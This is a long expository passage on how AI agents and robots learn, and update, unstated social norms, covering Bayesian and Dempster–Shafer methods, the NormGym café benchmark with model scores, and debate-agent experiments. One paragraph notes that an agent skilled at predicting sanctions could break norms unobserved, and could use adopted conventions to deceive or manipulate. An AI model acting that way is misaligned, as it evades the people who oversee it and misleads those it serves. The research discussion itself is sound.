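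Cranefield and colleagues attribute the older methods' failure to inferring too many norms. This explanation fits the plans-only method, which inferred between 25 and 27 norms, but not the sanctions-only method, which inferred about eight in the 1% condition. The test also favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated agents chose their paths exactly as it assumes and the true norms were all of types it could express.

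An earlier summary of the work, by Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015), reports higher figures. In a graph with almost 2,000 possible norms, the agent reached an F1 score of up to 0.95 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). Those results were preliminary, so the later experiments are a better guide to what the method can do.

### Keeping separate evidence for each place

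Sarathy and colleagues' agent only tracks how much its sources support each norm in each place. Unlike a Bayesian observer, it doesn't need a prior for each norm or a model of how people behave.

Each candidate is a set of norms with the same status and setting, such as which of 14 actions are permitted in the library. Those 14 actions give 2¹⁴, or 16,384, candidates. A source can be a visitor, a member of staff or a sign, and it can endorse a norm, reject it, or provide no information. A source that endorses or rejects all 14 norms identifies one candidate. The agent can give more weight to sources it considers reliable.

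For each norm, the agent keeps an interval [α, β], using a framework called Dempster–Shafer theory. The lower end α is the support for the norm, and the upper end β is 1 minus the support against it. An agent with no evidence starts at [0, 1]. After each observation, both ends move by the same rule:

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value given by the observation, where p₁ + p₂ = 1

If p₂ is 0.1 and the first source endorses talking, the interval for "talking is permitted" becomes [0.1, 1]. If the next source rejects it, the interval becomes [0.09, 0.9]. The width shrinks with each observation, whether or not the sources agree, so it measures how much evidence the agent has. The middle of the interval shows whether that evidence favours permission.

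Sarathy and colleagues tested this on their survey of 360 people, which also produced the 42% figure for talking in a library. The survey provides ten figures to compare with the intervals of their two simulated agents. The intervals of the agent that always knew its location contained all ten. Those of the agent that was unsure of its location near the boardroom's threshold missed six, two of them by only 0.01.

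These results come from single runs, and each "observation" was a participant's set of answers about what was permitted, not behaviour the agent had seen. A person who says that talking is permitted provides much clearer evidence than one who talks. To use the method in a real library, the robot would have to treat conduct as endorsement, so it would count a reader who is quiet because she is alone as evidence for a norm of silence.

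### Separating norms from desires

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) deals with this problem by modelling what people want. It assumes that everyone pursues their own interests within a shared set of norms, so if somebody passes up something they would enjoy, a norm may be the reason.

Their agents live in a simulated orchard. They earn rewards by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Each agent has its own territory and a role, such as farmer or cleaner. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including one that bans taking apples from other agents' land and another that requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watches them for 300 steps.

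The newcomer considers 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations) that combine conditions it can observe. Its initial belief in each norm is 0.05. To calculate how likely another agent's action is under a candidate norm, it plans from that agent's point of view. It estimates the long-run value Q of each available action as if that norm were the only one in force. It then takes the probability of choosing an action to be proportional to exp(Q), which assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the better option.

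In a simplified case, an agent can take a neighbour's apple, worth 1, or walk past it, worth 0. Without a norm, the probability of walking past is 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27. If a norm lowers the value of taking the apple by 1, both options are worth 0 and the probability rises to 0.5. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 1.9, and ten of them raise the newcomer's belief in the norm from 0.05 to 0.96.

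The newcomer adopts a norm once its belief in that norm reaches 0.95. After a quarter of the run, it had adopted 25% of the real norms on average, and 47% of the norms it had adopted were real. By the end, it had adopted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of those it had adopted were real. Watching for longer therefore led it to find more real norms but also raised the proportion of false ones among those it adopted. When only one norm was in force, just 6% of the norms it adopted were real.

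One cause of the low precision is that the newcomer evaluates each candidate norm as though no others existed, because 68 candidates form about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets, too many to compare. When a cleaner cleans the river at 30% pollution, a rule about cleaning at 40% can gain support from the same evidence. Such duplicates do little harm, because anyone who follows the stricter rule also satisfies the other. The low precision therefore exaggerates how badly the newcomer would behave. It also isn't comparable with the figures from Cranefield and colleagues, who scored conduct rather than rules.

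But some of the false norms would matter. The newcomer sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The river rarely became that polluted because the cleaner kept cleaning it, but if it did, an agent with this belief would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the millions that earlier agents needed to learn norms by trial and error. The comparison shows how much it helps an observer to know what others want and how the world works. A robot in a library would know much less about the visitors than the newcomer knew about the apple-eating agents.

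### Why observers infer the wrong norms

Regularities in behaviour need not come from norms. A researcher who always sits at the same table may just like the light there, and the robot can learn that this is a personal habit by watching where other people sit. A habit that everyone shares is harder to tell from a norm. If all the visitors use the east door because the bus stops there, watching more of them will strengthen the robot's false impression that the west door is off limits. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis that reviews this research, distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what people generally do, from injunctive norms, which people actively reinforce. The robot could tell them apart by seeing how others react when somebody uses the west door.

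Learners can create norms by misreading each other. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three newcomers together with no experienced agent to copy, each newcomer tried out possible norms and treated the others' behaviour as evidence. They often converged on pointless rules, such as not moving while facing east. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on language models also copy too much, imitating individual quirks along with the norm that a group enforces.

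Tolerated violations cause the opposite mistake. Librarians may let an elderly regular chat and ignore a noisy toddler, while expecting silence from everyone else. In the library calculation, each talker whom nobody hushes divides the odds of the norm by about 16. After six silent visitors, two such talkers would reduce the robot's belief in the norm to about 0.06, and the robot might then start talking and be hushed. The calculation's accuracy depends on its assumption that somebody hushes half of all talkers.

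An obligation that people often fail to meet can look like no obligation. One norm in the orchard obliged the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to run after the cleaner to do so. The newcomer's belief in this norm averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that a better learner would distinguish failing to meet an obligation from not having one.

Even a clear sanction may not reveal which norm somebody broke. Wynn and colleagues note that people often express disapproval through silence, avoidance or exclusion, without an explanation. If a visitor eats crisps while talking on the phone and a librarian glares, the robot has evidence for a ban on eating, a ban on phones, and perhaps a ban on crisps in particular. In Cranefield and colleagues' method, every candidate norm that the visitor would have broken at that moment gains equal support. The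 robot can separate them only when it sees somebody eat without talking on the phone, or make a call without eating. The method also assumes that sanctions follow violations immediately, so if the librarian waited until the visitor was leaving, the robot would treat the glare as evidence of a norm against whatever he was doing then.

An agent can mistake evidence about one place's norms for evidence about another's. In Sarathy and colleagues' simulation, neither agent received any information about drinking in the library. The agent that always knew its location kept the interval [0, 1], which correctly represents total ignorance. The agent that did not always know its location finished with [0.29, 0.89] because it attributed some of the boardroom's evidence to the library. A robot that learns norms at the checkout counter and acts in the reading room could make the same mistake with far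 more confidence.

The robot also needs to know what people are trying to do. A visitor who walks around the reading room may be avoiding it or looking for the toilets. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of goals and constraints can account for the same behaviour. Methods for learning constraints from demonstrations therefore usually assume that the goals are known, and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains what people do. As a result, they leave out any real norm that isn't needed to explain the observed behaviour.

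A related difficulty is that demonstrators may act inefficiently. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) suggests that the learner will then find alternative constraints that make their actions look optimal. For example, if a new librarian takes a long detour because she is lost, the robot could learn a rule against the direct route.

Finally, the true norm may not be among the candidates. Designers can list the conventions they recognise, but communities also have arbitrary ones. Partly for this reason, *NormGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, uses arbitrary norms specific to each community. Suppose the library forbids talking only in the evening, and the robot considers only a complete ban and no ban. If 15 of the first 100 visitors talk, the robot's belief in a complete ban rises above 0.999. If 20 of them talk, it falls below 0.01. In both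 cases, the robot is almost certain of a wrong conclusion. It could notice the problem by checking its predictions, because 15% and 20% are both far from the 5% expected under a complete ban and the 40% expected under no ban.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Some norms do not affect behaviour, so the robot cannot infer them from what people do, however long it watches. Suppose the library forbids visitors to climb the bookcases, but nobody would climb them even without the ban. Visitors are then equally likely to stay on the floor with or without the norm, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem is 1 and the robot's belief does not change. Since nobody violates the norm, the robot has no sanctions to learn from either.

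The same thing happens to a lesser degree when few people want to do what the norm forbids. Suppose 2% of visitors would sing if it were allowed, and 1% would sing even if it were banned. Seeing a hundred visitors not sing would raise an observer's belief in the ban from 0.5 to only about 0.73. In the talking example, six silent visitors raised it to 0.94.

This limit matters more for a robot than for a human newcomer, because a robot may have reason to do things that no visitor would consider. It might stretch a charging cable across an aisle, photograph every reader's desk to look for misplaced books, or vacuum the reading room in the afternoon. The robot can learn almost nothing from visitors' behaviour about whether these actions are acceptable, so it is likely to know very little about some of the norms that affect it most.

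*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) proves a similar limit for movement through space. From demonstrations of efficient, permitted movement, a learner can be certain only about the outermost layer of a forbidden region, one step deep, or only about its boundary if the movement is continuous. For example, the routes of visitors who walk around a roped-off exhibit can show a robot that the edge is off limits, but they cannot prove that the middle is too. What the routes reveal also depends on what the visitors are trying to minimise. If a visitor is minimising distance and walks in a straight line, no shorter route existed, so the walk is no evidence of a prohibition.

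Compliance also hides how much people want to do the forbidden thing. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that once a constraint stops people from doing something, the forbidden action could be far more attractive to them without changing what they do. Silent readers might be longing to talk or have nothing to say. The robot therefore cannot get its figure of 40%, the share of people who would talk if there were no norm, by watching people who obey one. It has to get the figure elsewhere, perhaps from a similar room where talking is allowed, and any error in it affects every later calculation.

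Norms attached to a role are also hard to learn, because few people demonstrate them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated six agents with limited lifespans, two in each role, so a newcomer could learn its role's duties from only one other agent. The group passed on at least one general prohibition even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but it lost its obligations even when they lived for 600. Agents regularly switched which norms they followed and abandoned long tasks halfway, which may partly explain the loss. Similarly, the library robot can watch hundreds of visitors, but it does the work of the staff, and if only two librarians are on duty, it has little evidence of what the library expects from its staff.

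## How well current AI agents learn norms they have not been told

Most of the learning programs described so far choose from a researcher's list of possible norms. An agent built on a large language model needs no list, because it can state a guess about a norm in words and revise it as it watches people. *NormGym* and the debate experiments by Wynn and colleagues test how well such agents do this. Gillian Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek of Johns Hopkins University worked on both studies.

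### The case for learning local norms

Normative competence is the ability to discover a community's norms through interaction and adapt to them. An agent with this ability notices a sanction, works out which behaviour caused it, and changes what it does next. The alternative is to give the agent a fixed set of norms in its instructions or through training.

Wynn and colleagues argue that a fixed set of norms cannot keep up, because there are so many norms, and they change quickly and are often arbitrary. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers or on a written set of principles. Both methods decide the values in advance, and even versions that represent different groups' values treat them as constant over time. A robot trained this way may know that libraries are usually quiet, but not that a particular library lets the chess club talk on Thursdays.

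Another argument is that people sustain many norms by objecting to violations or refusing to deal with violators. If AI agents take over much of the buying, hiring and advising that people do now, and cannot recognise violations, everyone else will have less reason to comply.

A fixed list also has the advantage that a manager can read it before the robot starts work, which isn't possible with norms the robot has yet to learn. Communities also enforce norms that they shouldn't. If the regulars frown whenever a homeless visitor sits down, a robot that treats every frown as evidence of a norm worth following would learn to turn such visitors away. An agent that predicts sanctions well could also use that skill to break norms when nobody is looking. Wynn and colleagues warn that the ability to adopt a group's conventions could make deception and manipulation easier. These are good reasons not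 to rely on learned norms alone. Designers can fix the legal duties and the protections for visitors in advance, and let the robot learn conventions such as where people queue.

### Why the experiments use arbitrary norms

If a language model keeps quiet in a simulated library, it may have learned the norm from the other visitors or remembered it from its training text. Experimenters can separate these explanations by enforcing a norm that nobody would expect. One norm in *NormGym* allows agents to move only on even-numbered turns, and one used by Wynn and colleagues requires every message to begin with the invented word "gramblix". A model may have seen similar rules in training, but it cannot have learned there which rule this particular community enforces.

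Such norms are less artificial than they look. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) distinguishes important rules from "silly rules", which groups enforce even though they don't directly affect anyone's welfare. Many dress codes are examples. Its simulations suggest that silly rules make groups more robust. According to *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), one possible reason is that silly rules give members more chances to see whether others still follow and enforce the group's rules. Serious violations may be too rare to show this.

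Arbitrary norms also prevent an agent from using its general knowledge, which would give it a good first guess in a real library. Scores on these tests therefore measure how well an agent learns norms without that knowledge, and do not predict how often it would break the norms of an ordinary workplace.

### A newcomer in a simulated café

*NormGym* places a newcomer on a grid that represents a café. The newcomer has to reach a destination, such as a seat, and then leave. It is part of a community of six to ten agents that move around the grid. A language model controls the newcomer, and simple planning programs control the others.

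One of 50 hidden norms applies in each run. Of these, 12 are about access (such as leaving only by the left door), 11 about procedure (moving only on certain turns), 16 about coordination (queueing in a zigzag) and 11 about allocation (sitting in the area reserved for one's shirt colour). The newcomer can physically break any of them. When an agent breaks the norm, everyone sees a red cross on it for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation, as many as it earns for completing both of its goals.

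The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, it chooses a move and records what it currently believes the norm is and how confident it is. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are usually violations to watch. The researchers then freeze the newcomer's last belief and test it in three new episodes in the café and three in another building. In each test, they make the shortest route to the goals break the norm, because otherwise an agent could comply by accident.

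The main measure is joint success, the share of test episodes in which the newcomer completes both goals without a single violation.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four smaller models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
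| Best human performance on each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals in the café, so finding a way around was not the main difficulty. The clearest evidence about the cause of the failures comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling it the norm raised its joint success by almost 47 percentage points, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The difference was largest for the queueing norms, where its score rose from 20.8% to 91.7%. The researchers did not run the same comparison for Claude Opus 5.

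The ranking of the two leading models is less certain. Each model learned each norm only once, and all the tests for that norm used the same final belief. The 150 café episodes are therefore not independent, and a second set of learning runs could change the 11-point gap.

The human figure of 88% means that at least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25 norms. Fifty people each attempted two norms, so about four people attempted each norm, and the researchers counted only the best performance. If each person had only a 41% chance of success on any norm, the chance that at least one of four people would succeed would be 1 − 0.59⁴, or about 88%. The figure is therefore compatible with a typical person doing worse than Claude Opus 5. The researchers collected it to check that people could solve the tasks, and it doesn't show that people are better at them.

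They also trained conventional learning programs by trial and error, with a million practice steps on each norm. When violations and collisions were not penalised, these programs achieved 98–100% of their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, the programs mainly learned to hold back when they didn't need to. They chose to wait on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they did nothing else. Their joint success was only 8–13%.

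### Learning from one's own mistakes but not from other people's

The stronger models' beliefs about the norm quickly became more accurate in the first 50 steps and then changed little, even though the models kept breaking it and being sanctioned. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to score each stated belief against the true norm, and human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of its scores.

The newcomer's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within a distance of six of a member of another group. During that time, other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction. The simulation marks every violation immediately, so a single unmarked move was enough to refute the belief. The model gave up the belief only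 when it received a penalty itself.

Limited memory does not fully explain this failure. The newcomer remembers only the last ten steps, but with about three such moves per step, its memory would still have contained around 30 counterexamples at a time.

The way the models received the evidence may explain part of the general pattern. The published prompts describe the newcomer's own sanctions in words, and its written memory keeps up to five older ones. Another agent's sanction appears only as a red cross in the current picture and is not kept in memory. A fairer comparison would put everyone's sanctions in the same written record. That change would probably matter less for learning from compliance, because the prompts already list the other agents' positions in words.

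Most people who took the test said they relied on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on learning from their own mistakes. A library robot that learns mainly from its own violations has to disturb readers to find out what disturbs them. It also can't safely learn norms whose violation does serious harm.

A model that finds the right norm may also add others that do not exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules in its final belief, and 43% of the rules it listed were spurious, meaning they were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. In one run, it correctly described how to queue but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Joint success does not penalise such additions unless they stop the newcomer from completing its task, so a robot could score well while unnecessarily avoiding half of the library. The measure therefore detects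 unwitting violations better than needless restraint.

### Training produced small gains

The researchers also tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, using norms from the same family each time. The most successful training combined choosing a permitted move with judging whether another agent's proposed move would break the norm. Joint success in the café rose from zero to 13.7% (seven of 51 test episodes).

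The model did learn the exercises. Training on judgment alone raised its accuracy at judging moves from 53% to 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The only evidence in that exercise was the history of other agents' behaviour and sanctions, which the prompt contained. A small model can apparently make some use of this evidence when it is in the prompt, although the model may have learned which kinds of move tend to be violations without identifying the norm. When the model returned to the full task, its beliefs still barely changed after it watched others.

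A separate reasoning step may help more than this kind of training. In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used one component to infer an environment's hidden rules from past interactions and guide a second component that acted. Performance rose by an average of 14–19 points on five text-based tasks. Those rules were not social norms, so the result doesn't show that the method would help an agent learn from somebody else's sanction.

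### A community that ignores outsiders

Wynn and colleagues studied a community of agents that discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. One agent, a newcomer, runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that answers more accurately when it can read the other agents' reasoning. Two established agents, which run on GPT-5 Nano, follow a hidden norm about how to write messages. They share their answers if the newcomer's last message follows the norm, and otherwise reply only "No response." Over a series of 50 questions, the newcomer goes from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

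The refusal is a much less informative sanction than a red cross on a grid. The newcomer learns from it only that something about a message was wrong, and the message may be 200 words long. The established agents always comply, so the newcomer never sees anyone else sanctioned.

The researchers first gave the newcomer only a memory of its last ten discussions. It mostly failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. They then added a "normative module", a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before it is sent. They compared four designs.

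| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match the communication patterns in past conversations, without stating a norm |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the norm in one or two sentences, then edits the message to satisfy the description |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each established agent believes the norm to be, combines this with the newcomer's own guess, then edits |
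| Contrastive | Compares the established agents' messages with newcomer messages that drew refusals, then edits |

The modules greatly improved compliance, and Wynn and colleagues conclude that agents need some explicit structure for reasoning about norms. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that structure. The memory-only newcomer isn't told about any norm and is only encouraged to restart the discussion if others won't engage. Three of the modules' prompts refer to a norm or criterion the newcomer must satisfy, and Direct Edit's prompt includes a request for messages that match the others. Telling the memory-only newcomer that a norm existed might have produced some of the same gain.

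The newcomer followed the norm most often under Direct Edit, averaging 61%. With Gemma 4 31B inside the module, the average across the four designs was 69%, compared with about 35% for both Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. The newcomer did best on norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, following them 61% of the time. It followed norms that required an exact count, such as using "true" exactly twice, 17% of the time. It may have identified some of these norms but miscounted. Nobody tested these agents with the norm stated, so miscounting is harder to distinguish from missing the norm than it was in the café.

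Small changes in wording had large effects. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when the norm required that word instead. An agent with a general method for finding norms should not do so much worse with one nonsense word than another.

The Contrastive module's editing prompt allows only plain text with no special characters, but 16 of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji. This avoidable conflict may explain the module's failures on those norms.

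### Copying habits along with the norm

In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a lightning symbol, while one agent also habitually used a star. Agents that followed the norm better also copied these habits more. Many agents copied habits more often than they followed the norm. One Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning symbol but also listed the star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements.

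Direct Edit's copying is weak evidence of confusion, because the module is prompted to match the other agents' communication patterns. The evidence from the other modules is stronger. The Theory of Mind module is prompted to look for what every established agent does, which should exclude one agent's habit. It and the Contrastive module copied somewhat less, but neither solved the problem.

The researchers then added a drawback to copying. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out 12 numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. Accuracy and compliance fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. Gemma 4 31B had followed the norms best, but its scores on both measures fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues cite earlier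 research showing that children, by contrast, copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback.

They conclude that the agents continued to copy indiscriminately. This is a reasonable reading, but they infer it mainly from the fall in accuracy and compliance, and long, elaborate examples could also make the norm harder to find. A direct count of the sonnets and numbered steps would be better evidence.

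*NormGym* reports that other agents' habits can mislead a model even when it does not mistake the habit for the norm. The researchers chose eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the other agents an additional habit, such as pausing after every move. The model never took the habit itself for the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight. Its performance fell on the other two, each of which forbade a particular exit. In one of these cases, it interpreted the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the forbidden door.

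Much of the contrast could come from how the researchers selected the norms. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 44% of episodes overall, and the test with added habits included only norms it had already learned without difficulty. Habits are more likely to mislead an agent when the evidence for the true norm is weak. The original scores were also perfect and could only stay the same or fall, so chance might explain some of the decline.

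GPT-5.6 Sol is also far more capable than the small models used for most of the debates. But greater capability did not prevent copying within the debate experiments, where the agents that followed norms best also copied most. This relationship may reverse for stronger models, but neither study tests that.

The café also gives the newcomer better evidence for telling habits from norms. The newcomer can see who receives a red cross and for which move, and it can ignore a habit without being sanctioned. In the debates, an agent that leaves out both the norm and a habit gets the same refusal as one that leaves out only the norm. Copying everything is therefore a fairly sensible way to gain entry, at least until copying has a downside. But every other agent in the café shared the added habit, whereas the habits in the debates belonged to individuals, which should have made them easier to dismiss.

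The studies also count different things as errors. Wynn and colleagues count any copied habit, even if the agent also follows the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol could have picked up the habit of pausing, which they would count as an error, and still kept its perfect score in the café. The spurious rules in Claude Opus 5's beliefs resemble the debate agents' lists of unnecessary symbols, so the studies probably disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debates and adding habits to all 50 norms in the café would help to settle the disagreement.

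### Conditions that neither study tested

Both studies keep the norm fixed while the newcomer learns it, so neither measures how quickly an agent notices that a norm has changed. The stronger models in the café stopped improving their beliefs after about 50 steps, which suggests they might be slow to notice a change.

Sanctions in both studies arrive immediately and follow fixed rules, whereas a reader in a library may put up with the robot's talking all afternoon and complain to the manager the next day.

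The communities in these experiments consist of programs that follow a norm reliably, except in the café's learning phase, which includes an agent that ignores it. Real communities are less consistent and have many norms at once, while these experiments enforce one at a time. The café's newcomer knows from its instructions that there is a norm to infer, but it cannot ask anyone what the norm is.

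GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement from 44.0% to 90.7% is the most useful result for someone deploying a robot now. Staff who can put a local norm into words should tell it to the robot rather than expect the robot to infer it from their disapproval.

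## Keeping norm knowledge current when norms change

What a robot knows about a norm can go out of date, even if staff told it the norm directly. If in June the library lifts its ban on talking, a robot that learned of the ban in May will keep quiet needlessly. If the library bans photographing readers' desks, a robot that photographs them to look for misplaced books will start breaking a norm by carrying on as before.

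### Why norms change

Authorities change some norms by decision, as when a legislature repeals a statute or a library's management rewrites the visitor regulations. They may do so because a norm no longer serves its purpose. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, imagine a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h, whose designers want no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. A car that obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes. The designers could raise the limit to 20 km/h, apply it only in heavy traffic, or apply it only to the first half of the road.

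All three changes are relaxations, meaning that some courses of events stop being violations and none become violations. A strengthening is the reverse. Any other replacement is an alteration, such as changing which of two cars has to wait where a road narrows. An agent that doesn't know about a relaxation can keep following the old norms without breaking the new ones, though it restricts itself needlessly. If the change was a strengthening or an alteration, the agent can obey the old norms perfectly and still commit violations.

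Software can revise norms too. In *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, the same three researchers simulate a city where 10% of the cars drive themselves. A supervising program chooses among 12 sets of obligations, such as using adaptive traffic lights, and can choose differently for day and night and for normal and extreme weather. It records whether the norms kept travel times and accidents down. Once its estimates have settled, it checks whether the chance of achieving both goals reaches the designer's threshold, which is 0.95 in one example. If not, it revises the norms for the situation with the worst results. It may relax or disable a norm that does harm, and may strengthen one that cars often violate if obeying it helps.

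Designers can also keep the norm and change only the sanction. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe cutting a fine from €10,000 to €5 so that more drivers break an unhelpful speed limit. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) automate such changes in a traffic simulator. An agent that learns norms from sanctions could mistake the tiny fine for a repeal of the limit.

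Other norms change as people add exceptions. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) use Plato's example that people ought to return what they have borrowed, unless it is a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. The exception leaves the original sentence unchanged but makes it apply to fewer cases. A robot that rereads only the sentence about talking could therefore miss an exception the management added on another page.

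Conventions can change without anyone deciding to change them. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) adopts a view from social science that a norm rests on people's expectations about what others typically do and what they ought to do. If enough visitors start talking in a reading room, newcomers stop expecting silence there, and fewer readers feel entitled to object. In the paper's simulation, 12 agents built on language models repeatedly chose how much to pay into a shared fund. From one round to the next, they moved their payments towards both the amount they thought typical and the amount they thought proper. This fits the paper's view of how norms change, although the language models may have picked up the pattern from writing about people.

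### Adding, removing and revising a norm

The standard logical theory of changing one's mind is called AGM, after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who presented it in a 1985 paper. It describes changes to a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences imply.

| Operation | What it does to the set |
|---|---|
| Expansion | Adds a sentence and whatever now follows |
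| Contraction | Removes a sentence, and enough of the others that they no longer imply it |
| Revision | Removes whatever implies the opposite of a new sentence, then adds the new sentence |

Contraction is harder than crossing out a line. Suppose the library's regulations contain these three sentences:

- Talking is forbidden in the reading room.
- The reading room is a quiet area.
- Talking is forbidden in quiet areas.

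If the management deletes only the sentence that forbids talking in the reading room, talking there is still forbidden, because this follows from the other two sentences, that the reading room is a quiet area and that talking is forbidden in quiet areas. To lift the ban, the management also has to give up one of those two. If the reading room stops being a quiet area, any ban on phones in quiet areas stops applying there too. If the management drops the general ban on talking in quiet areas, people may also talk in the archive. Logic doesn't determine which of these the management wants. The management could avoid the choice by adding an exception for the reading room, which lawyers call a derogation. A robot that learns only that a sentence was deleted should work out what the remaining ones imply before it starts talking.

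Removing a norm can also bring another one back into effect. If the ban on talking outranks the duty to answer visitors, the duty doesn't apply in the reading room until the ban is removed. Governatori and Rotolo point out in *Changing Legal Systems* (2008) that this conflicts with AGM, in which contraction may only remove sentences.

Their more basic objection to using AGM for law is that a norm links conditions to a consequence, whereas AGM works on the conclusions. Suppose a rule makes people with high incomes pay the top tax rate, and Nino has a high income. The set of conclusions then contains "Nino's income is high" and "the top rate applies". If a program removes the first conclusion and rebuilds the rules from what is left, it produces a rule that the top rate applies whatever anyone earns. Similarly, a robot that stores only "talking is forbidden here" cannot determine whether that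 conclusion should survive when a rule changes. It should store each conclusion with the rules that support it. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, later softened the objection, saying that revising the rules themselves rather than the conclusions can, with some restrictions, represent significant aspects of legal change.

Abrogation ends a norm for the future but may leave some of its past effects in place. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, a norm in force in 2006 classes anyone with an income below €5,000 as needy, and another gives needy people a free council house. In 2007 the legislature abrogates the income norm, sets a new limit of €3,000, and offers needy people medical aid. Jurists may argue that someone who earns €4,000 keeps the house but can't use the old classification to claim medical aid. If the legislature had annulled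 the income norm instead, that person would lose the right to the house too. An agent that handles such claims therefore needs to know both whether a norm is still in force and which of its effects outlast it.

### How a belief goes out of date

Suppose the robot believes to degree 0.99 that talking is forbidden in the reading room, as it did after watching visitors in the earlier example, and then spends a year at another branch. Suppose also that each month there is a 3% chance that the ban disappears if it exists, or appears if it doesn't. Without new evidence, the robot should update its belief every month:

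new belief = 0.97 × old belief + 0.03 × (1 − old belief)

After one month, the belief is 0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01, or about 0.96. The gap between the belief and 0.5 shrinks by 6% each month, so after n months the belief is 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.94ⁿ. After 12 months, it is 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.476, or about 0.73.

A little new evidence restores most of the lost confidence. With the likelihoods from the earlier example, six silent visitors would raise the belief from 0.73 to 0.98. One visitor who talks and gets hushed would raise it to 0.94. But if a visitor talks and nobody reacts, the belief would fall to 0.15.

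The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of change, as the table shows for a robot that starts at 0.99.

| Chance of change each month | Belief after 12 months | If a visitor then talks and somebody hushes them | If a visitor then talks and nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | above 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 3% | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
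| 10% | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

A robot that assumes norms never change would still be fairly sure of the ban after hearing the conversation that nobody hushed, while one with the same observations that assumes a 3% rate of change would think the ban had probably ended. Designers should therefore estimate the rate from records where they can. If the library changed four of its 40 rules last year, about 0.9% a month is a reasonable starting estimate. A fire regulation probably needs a lower rate than a convention about where people queue.

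Using the same rate in both directions is also a simplification, because it makes every belief the robot doesn't recheck drift towards 0.5, even though most things a robot might do are not forbidden. If bans disappear at 3% a month but appear at only 0.5%, the belief is 0.70 after a year, close to the earlier 0.73, but 0.24 after five years instead of 0.51.

Real changes also come in bursts. The rules may stay the same for months and then change at a committee meeting or when a new manager arrives. If the robot knows the date of the meeting, it should lower its confidence in the old rules on that day, instead of a little every month, and check the new minutes.

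### Telling a change from a violation

When the robot hears someone talk in the reading room, the ban on talking may have ended or the person may be breaking it. Other people's reactions help the robot decide which, as they did when it first learned the ban. Someone hushing the talker suggests a violation, but if no one does, the ban may have changed.

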